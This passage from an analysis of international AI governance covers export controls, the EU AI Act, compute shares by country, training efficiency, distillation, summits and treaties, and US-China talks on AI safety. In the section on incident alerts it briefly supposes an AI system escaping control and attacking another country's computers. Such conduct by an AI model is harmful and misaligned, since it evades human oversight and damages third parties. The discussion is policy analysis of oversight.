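China now uses export controls too. It dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, and began requiring export licenses for several of them in April 2025. That October it announced rules covering goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover chips made abroad with American tools. It suspended the October rules the next month as part of a trade truce. Export controls have thus spread both because allies and transit countries adopted matching rules under pressure and because China, the target of the American controls, copied the method.

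### Rules that follow the product

A large market can spread its rules abroad without restricting exports. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because companies often apply European Union standards worldwide. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European rules. If those rules are the strictest and making one version of its product costs less than making two, it will sell the European version everywhere. Having paid to comply, it may then ask its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors.

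Bradford's conditions are demanding. The market must be too large to abandon, the regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules, and what it regulates must be hard to move elsewhere. Europe's rules on consumer products often qualify because the consumers live in Europe. AI only partly meets the last condition, which is that a company can't cheaply split its product by region.

Training a frontier model costs so much that no company would train one for Europe and another for everybody else. A European rule about how developers train or test a model could therefore affect the model that Americans and Brazilians use. But companies can easily switch off a feature or hold back a product for users in one region. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from Europe because of uncertainty about the rules.

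#### The AI Act so far

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, contains both sorts of rule. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

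The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. As Bradford's theory would predict, most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

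The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, saying that companies still lacked the standards they needed to comply. Under changes made in 2026, most now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. It is hard to say how far this influenced the EU, because many European companies wanted a delay too.

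Other governments have borrowed selectively from European AI rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, which resembles the European approach. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. California and New York have also passed AI laws. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which the Brussels think tank CERRE produced with support from Amazon and Microsoft, describes these state laws as broadly in line with the Biden administration's earlier policy. If so, they are weak evidence of European influence.

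The Brussels effect has been real for the few companies that train the largest models, but it is doubtful whether it has reached the many more that use AI to hire people or lend money. Yet rules on use need to be followed most widely.

Market rules also have limited power to halt training. The EU's AI Act mostly applies to models and systems that a company puts on the European market or uses there. A developer that trains a dangerous model in Texas or Hangzhou and keeps it for itself has no European sales to lose, so rules on market access can't reach it. Chip controls can still reach that developer if it needs foreign chips.

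### Neither common rules nor mutual acceptance

Governments that regulate the same product differently can still spare companies from having to meet every set of rules. They can either *harmonise*, by adopting common rules, or use *mutual recognition*, where each government keeps its own rules but accepts products that meet the other's. One argument is that the largest AI powers will do neither.

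Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects attempts at wide harmonisation to run into trouble because the stakes are high and governments' interests differ. Governments compete through AI regulation, privacy law and intellectual property, while companies play them off against each other. A government that is stricter than its neighbours may lose business to them, which is a reason to agree on common rules. Clubs of countries with similar interests might manage to harmonise, though the overall pressure is towards isolation.

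CERRE's account of the main players in 2026 fits this. China subordinates its AI companies to the state's aims. The American government has moved in the same direction and now tries to influence everything from chips to models, chiefly to win its race with China. Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and other middle powers are the most in favour of common international rules, preferably non-binding ones, but most of the leading companies are based elsewhere, so these governments have the least to harmonise. CERRE advises the EU to join them and offer a rival model. This would be a club of the kind Lancieri has in mind, but it would not include the US or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

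Mutual recognition requires less of governments because nobody has to change their laws, but each government must trust the other's inspectors. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories. Although they were allies checking for problems such as contaminated pills, American regulators did not recognise the inspectors of every EU member until 2019. An American official who accepted a Chinese certificate that a model is safe, or a Chinese official who accepted an American one, would be relying on a rival government that may want to conceal what the model can do.

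The argument is weaker for routine matters such as technical standards. Rivals already share standards for telephones and shipping containers, as we would expect from Earnest's simulations. The prediction of isolation is most plausible for rules that would slow down one country's best developers, and a halt or speed limit on AI development would require such rules.

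## Measurements: how few countries can build frontier AI

A pact between the United States and China would achieve most of what a worldwide agreement could only if hardly anyone else could build frontier AI. People who expect this usually point to how few countries hold most of the world's compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Those shares are close to those in the earlier example of countries A and B, where the two largest could sustain a pact as long as little of the activity moved elsewhere.

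### Where the chips are and who owns them

Abecassis and colleagues took their shares from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI listed large clusters of AI chips and added up their performance by country. Clusters in the United States accounted for about three quarters of the total in May 2025. The blueprint describes this share as control, although it measures where the clusters are located.

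The list probably missed most of the world's chips. A chart in the blueprint shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 in October 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

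A newer count, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of assembly, so these records can show where the chips go next. By this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain.

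The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China"). China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, and its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Ownership of AI compute is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are outside the United States, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. If Chinese companies rent an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, its chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

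| What the figure covers | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Compute added since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| New compute, by destination | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | – |
| Compute that the five American companies own | End of 2025 | 71% | – | – |

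For a treaty, location matters because a government can send inspectors to a building on its territory or cut off the power. Ownership matters because a government can give orders to its own companies. Neither is enough to give a government control, and a country can have much more of one than the other. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam.

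If the customs figures are right, the rest of the world now has more compute than China. But that compute is spread over many countries, American companies own part of it, and very little of it goes into training the largest models. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models by the country of their developers, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

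### How far behind the followers are

Compute is only an input, so it also helps to compare the models themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models on a single scale and finds that the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year. The top ten models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

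Most estimates of China's lag behind the United States are similar in size. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* puts the American lead at seven months, and Brookings puts it at "several months or more".

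The newest leading Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it matched a closed American model within 93 days, but on a different index it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test, so a government worried about hacking would learn little from general rankings. In rankings based on which answers people prefer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, as Futurism reported from Stanford's annual AI Index. But when a study in July tested models on cyberattacks, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,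 study shows*). Days earlier, analysts had suggested that Kimi K3 could narrow the overall gap to weeks.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic reveals its loss curves and three powerful internal models") describes models that Anthropic built in August, September and November 2026 and has not released. The November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The American lead is therefore probably longer than four to seven months, unless Chinese developers are holding back equally strong models.

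#### Is there a third country?

France is the best candidate for a third country with a developer at or near the frontier. In late October 2026 the Paris company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model's size shows that Mistral can carry out a large project, but not how capable the model is. Abecassis and colleagues judged Mistral's earlier models to be below the frontier but comparable to it. It seems plausible but uncertain that Large 4 is within a year of the best American models. If it is, three countries have developers at or near the frontier.

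Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, comes from another American company, so it doesn't add a country to the count. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

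Many more countries can run a strong model than can build one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 GPUs. A university or a well-funded criminal group could afford that many.

### The same result gets cheaper every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

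To get this number, they had to separate two reasons newer models do better: developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. They first placed 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training method stayed the same while compute varied, so they could measure the effect of compute alone. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 raised a model's score by 0.168 on average.

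Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297 a year at constant compute. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take a sixth as many a year from now and a thirty-sixth as many, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years from now. The table shows how this changes with other rates. The last column assumes a cluster of 24,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has the same number of chips.

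| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in two years | Time on 24,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 4 months |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 days |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3 days |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | About an hour |

Ho and colleagues consider rates from 1× to 50× possible. The range is so wide because the estimates from the three Llama families differed greatly (about 4×, 5× and 20×), and the researchers don't know why the newest family's was so high. The rate of 3× comes from an earlier study, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses along with a yearly gain of 1.3× in how much computing a dollar buys. Together, that 1.3× gain and the sixfold estimate would make a given result about 60 times cheaper in two years.

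Even at 3×, inspectors who watched only runs above 10^26 operations would soon miss models as capable as those the limit was meant to catch. They would have to lower the limit regularly, and each time they would have to inspect more data centres, probably in more countries.

A limit of 10^26 may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心. A machine like Jupiter could therefore, in principle, have done the final training run of a leading model in four months or less.

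That doesn't mean Germany could have built Claude. A developer also has to run many experiments to design the final run, and it needs data and skilled staff. Jupiter's chips are also meant for many scientific projects. But most rich countries evidently lack the method and the staff more than the chips for one run, and export controls restrict the movement of people and ideas much less than that of chips. By the count of Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China.

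Small developers may not get the full sixfold gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A country with modest clusters would then improve more slowly than the average rate. But Stanford HAI reports that a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

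### Learning from a stronger model

Ho and colleagues left out models made by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that distils can save more compute than their estimate implies, because the leader has already used its own compute for much of the learning.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is common and is not in itself illegal. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official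 who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute argues that this lag fits a cycle of copying each American release better than it fits independent research. The pattern is suggestive, but a steady lag could also arise if Chinese engineers read the same papers as American engineers and had fewer chips to test the ideas on. Anthropic also wants the American government to disrupt distillation, and would gain commercially if the government did so.

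The effect of a halt depends partly on how much followers rely on distillation to keep up. A company that learns mainly from American models can come close to them but has no obvious way to overtake them. If the leaders stopped training, such followers would catch up and then slow down sharply, while followers with strong research of their own would keep going. The leaders could also slow distillation by keeping their best models private, as Anthropic has so far done with the three internal ones, but then they couldn't sell access to those models.

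### Why the lead may last

Training a frontier model is getting more expensive, even as any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost more than $20 billion. They conclude that no single middle-sized country could keep up, and propose that several pool their resources. Their projections rely on public estimates, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude. Still, he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress.

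American companies plan to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. In 2025, Chinese spending on AI infrastructure was nearly $100 billion, about a third of the American total. Figures for private investment overstate the gap, because private AI investment that year was about 21 times as high in the United States as in China, according to Stanford figures reported by Futurism.

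China's largest projects are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less money to close the gap.

The lead in compute could matter even more once AI systems do much of the research. Suppose two countries have the same model, but one has 72% of the world's compute and the other has 1%. The first can run 72 times as many copies, each working on the next model, and can test far more of their ideas. Stealing or downloading the model would not remove this advantage. Automated research could also make training costs fall faster, which would help followers once the new methods leaked.

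This advantage can't keep growing at the present rate. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which is possible only because other companies still use most of it. Once the top developers have taken a much larger share, they will have to wait for new chips. Chip sales are still growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A small country that kept a constant share of those sales would get 2.5 times as much computing power each year, and at the sixfold rate it could do 15 times as much with it.

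### Which risks stay with a few countries

These trends support different conclusions because some dangers depend on being ahead and others on reaching a fixed level of ability. A race to build systems that improve themselves is a danger of the first kind. It involves the United States, China and possibly France, and that probably won't change for several years if nobody stops racing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 the United States will still have nearly 70% of the world's compute, China about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%.

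A halt would change this, because the frontier would stop moving. French or other developers less than a year behind could then reach it using existing methods. They might be slower to pass it, since the leaders would no longer be publishing research or releasing better models to learn from. A reasonable guess is that two countries could maintain an effective halt without involving others for one to three years, or possibly less if existing chips could still be sold to third countries.

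The number of countries that can build a model with a fixed dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, grows much faster. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained two years from now on 1,000 H100s in under three months, which would be within reach of dozens of governments and many companies. Open weights could spread the same ability sooner, perhaps four to twelve months after it first appears in a closed model, although the results on cyberattacks suggest a longer delay for some skills.

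A small group of governments could still lengthen that delay, because nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from American, Chinese and French companies. The three governments could require developers to test for such abilities before publishing the weights, since nobody can recall the weights once people around the world have downloaded them.

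## The record of AI agreements so far

Governments have been negotiating about the dangers of advanced AI for only three years. Three years after its adoption, the Kyoto Protocol was still about four years from taking effect. The record is too short to show whether countries keep their promises on AI, but groups of very different numbers of countries have already made such promises.

### Summits

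The first large agreement was the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep meeting. The declaration set no limits on what anyone could build and required no inspections.

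Later summits drew more governments and turned to other subjects. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. The declaration was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits, and everything in it was voluntary.

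The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, so this is weak evidence that agreements lose depth as more countries join. The host also strongly influences a summit's subject, and India wanted to talk about access.

Governments word these texts in ways that make them easy to sign. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds three recurring ideas in documents from the UN, the OECD, the G7, NATO and others: AI begins a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings great opportunities along with great risks. A government that wants investment and one that fears a catastrophe can both sign a text based on these ideas.

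The summits did have useful by-products. Bletchley led to a regular scientific report on AI safety, backed by about 30 countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No government promised as much at any of these meetings, though each company sets its own thresholds.

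### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither body can make rules, and neither deals with military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to do so, and 117 voted in favor.

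Guterres wants governments to go further. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

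A year is very little time for that. The trade agreements that Moser and Rose studied took 28 months on average, and most had far fewer parties. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to finish the work. In 2023 Guterres set a similar deadline, calling for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in late November 2026 he was still urging governments to open negotiations.

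They could probably meet the new deadline with another voluntary text, but the United States might not sign even that. Four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

### Groups of about ten to fifty

The only binding treaty in this record came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, but it got none in its first year.

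The convention would require members to make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights. Each government may choose how to deal with the risks from private companies' AI. The convention leaves out national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It is legally binding but wouldn't slow down a frontier developer, and it would have especially little effect in EU countries, whose own AI Act is stricter.

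A second group of this size is the network of national AI safety institutes, formed in 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The institutes test models together and compare their methods. They have no power over companies, and their ability to test is limited. According to Chatham House, a think tank in London, regulators mostly lack the computing power to examine frontier models independently and rely on what developers tell or show them. Britain committed £100 million to its institute over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

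#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

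The text is more specific than anything from the summits. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so others can compare them. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Qualifications in the declaration weaken some of these commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it need not change anything. The declaration sets no deadlines, common limit on risk or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

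It is particularly vague about open-weight models, which could spread dangerous abilities to many countries. The developers acknowledge the benefits of publishing weights and the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but they don't promise to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no results. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in one sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to check that either country complies.

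The two governments did not announce another step on AI safety until September 2026. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days after the proposal, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed they would set up such a mechanism. They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

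CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Trump had already rejected a slowdown because he believed it would help China catch up.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

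Trump and Xi made the latest promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but how much it restricts depends largely on what counts as "major" and how much a human has to do. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

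### Did smaller groups promise more?

| Agreement | Members | United States and China | Binding? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Both | No | None |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Both are UN members, but the US opposed the panel's membership | No | None |
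| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Needs five ratifications to start | US signed, China did not | Yes, for countries that ratify | Reports to the other members |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | US only | No | Joint tests, with developers' consent |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Neither government | No | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | 2 countries | Both | No | None |
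| Incident channel and military promise, 2026 | 2 countries | Both | No | None announced |

The two-country agreements are among the shallowest on the list. The one binding treaty has many signatories, and a group of nine governments made the most detailed safety promises. But these groups chose different subjects, so it is fairer to compare what they did on the same subject.

The United States and China have made nearly the same promise about nuclear weapons as a much larger group of countries. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Biden and Xi's statement two months later promised no more than the Seoul document, but it included China. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration,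 and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Several groups also took up incident alerts, all within ten weeks in autumn 2026. The United States and China, the smallest group, went a little further than the others by agreeing to create a specific channel, though they had yet to say what either country must report. The Paris signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems. To do this, they saw value in strengthening existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Guterres asked all countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

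An alert channel is also one of the easier things for rivals to agree on. If one country's AI system escaped control and attacked computers in the other, the first country's government would want to explain quickly that the attack was not deliberate. A government that stayed silent about a less visible incident would break no limit and probably wouldn't get caught. The channel could therefore work well in some emergencies without showing whether the two countries would keep a promise that required them to give something up.

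In this record, small groups have not made deeper commitments than large ones. The advantage of the two-country format is that the American government will currently use it. Trump's administration rejects global rules and stayed out of the Paris Call, but it is willing to talk to Beijing. The American government's preferences seem to matter more than the number of countries. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's convention. After the next election it refused to sign in Paris, and a year later it endorsed the larger declaration in New Delhi.

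### Why the talks are stuck

Chatham House thinks that competition between the United States and China has stalled discussions of global AI governance. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present.

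Neither obstacle depends on how many countries take part. A treaty between only the United States and China would still have to restrain American companies and include some way of checking Chinese ones. The incident channel avoided both obstacles because it doesn't restrain companies or check on them.

Chatham House does think that the number of countries matters at the UN, where negotiators work by consensus and may weaken a text until everybody can accept it. Critics said this happened to the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on technology that UN members adopted in 2024. Chatham House also points out that the UN generally cannot override its members on technology and lacks the speed and expertise to keep up with it. US withdrawal from bodies such as the World Health Organization has weakened the UN system further.

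### What smaller countries want

Many governments without frontier developers care more about getting AI than about restraining it. Chatham House finds that countries in the Global South often put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Middle powers worry that they will be cut off from the best technology, which makes them reluctant to regulate strictly.

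At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Such pools might persuade many more countries to join. Bernauer and his colleagues found that environmental treaties with aid for developing countries attracted far more ratifications than similar treaties without it. But chips could also help recipients train the dangerous models that the agreement is meant to restrict, especially as training gets cheaper. Donors could reduce this risk by running the pools themselves and screening large training runs, though recipients would then have less of the independence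 that Mottley asked for.

A government can also get access by joining a group that isn't about safety. The United States leads one called Pax Silica, whose partners share an interest in secure supply chains for chips and other AI technology. Chatham House describes it as a coalition based on capabilities and economic advantage, not on common values. Anton Leicht, a scholar it cites, believes such a bargain may eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values could. If he is right, smaller countries may follow the American government mainly on trade and chips, and on AI safety only if it asks them to.

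### Many overlapping bodies

No single organisation is in charge of AI, and some researchers think this is workable. Different bodies can do different jobs. The institutes can develop tests, the Council of Europe can deal with human rights, and the United States and China can warn each other about accidents. A government that blocks one body can't block all of them. The bodies can also build on each other's work, as when the Paris signatories turned to the network of institutes to make test results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries.

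The drawback is that most countries belong to few of these bodies. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Natorski calls it a paradox that there are hundreds of guides and frameworks but only a few states are continuously active in the most important ones. Adding more bodies could make participation even more uneven, because a small foreign ministry can't staff them all. Overlap also lets governments choose the body with the weakest requirements. In July 2025 China proposed its own world AI organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, so the network could also split into two rival ones.

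A system of overlapping bodies seems well suited to sharing testing methods and accident reports, which are useful even if some countries ignore them. It would be a poor way to organise a halt to frontier training, because a country capable of such training could join only the bodies that don't require a halt.

### Waiting for a crisis

The experts who expected no slowdown deal from the presidents' meeting in September were right. Over the longer term, Chatham House forecasts that governments are unlikely to coordinate before a crisis, and that a durable system may emerge only during one, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. This forecast applies to two countries as much as to 190.

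A large group of countries moved quickly after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. By late September, they had negotiated and adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify others of accidents whose radiation might cross borders, and it took effect a month later. The Soviet Union, which had kept quiet about Chernobyl for nearly three days, signed it at once. The treaty was modest, however, because it required countries to report accidents but did not restrict which reactors they could build.

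## Proposals that start with the United States and China

Advocates of a halt have drafted agreements that governments could adopt if a crisis changed their minds, and several begin with the United States and China. The drafts differ most in how they treat the other 191 members of the United Nations. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby also argued for starting with the two countries. He wants them to make a deal on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

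### Krueger's three steps

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, has the shortest plan. He proposes a conditional pause that company leaders would agree to first, followed by the United States and China, before it becomes international. He focuses on the United States because China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating," as quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

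Marchers in San Francisco asked AI companies to take the first step. According to the novelist Robin Sloan, who joined them, they wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. No company would have to pause alone. But the major labs include Chinese ones, so even a deal among companies would have to cover both countries, and a single refusal would release all the others from their commitments. All-or-nothing rules worked well in McEvoy's experiment, but a company that refuses keeps its products and customers.

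The promise could still help, because a government has less to fear from negotiating once its companies have said they would accept the result. Campaigners made a similar argument at a march of more than 300 people in London in February 2026. According to PauseAI (2026), public support from chief executives would be the first step towards binding international regulation.

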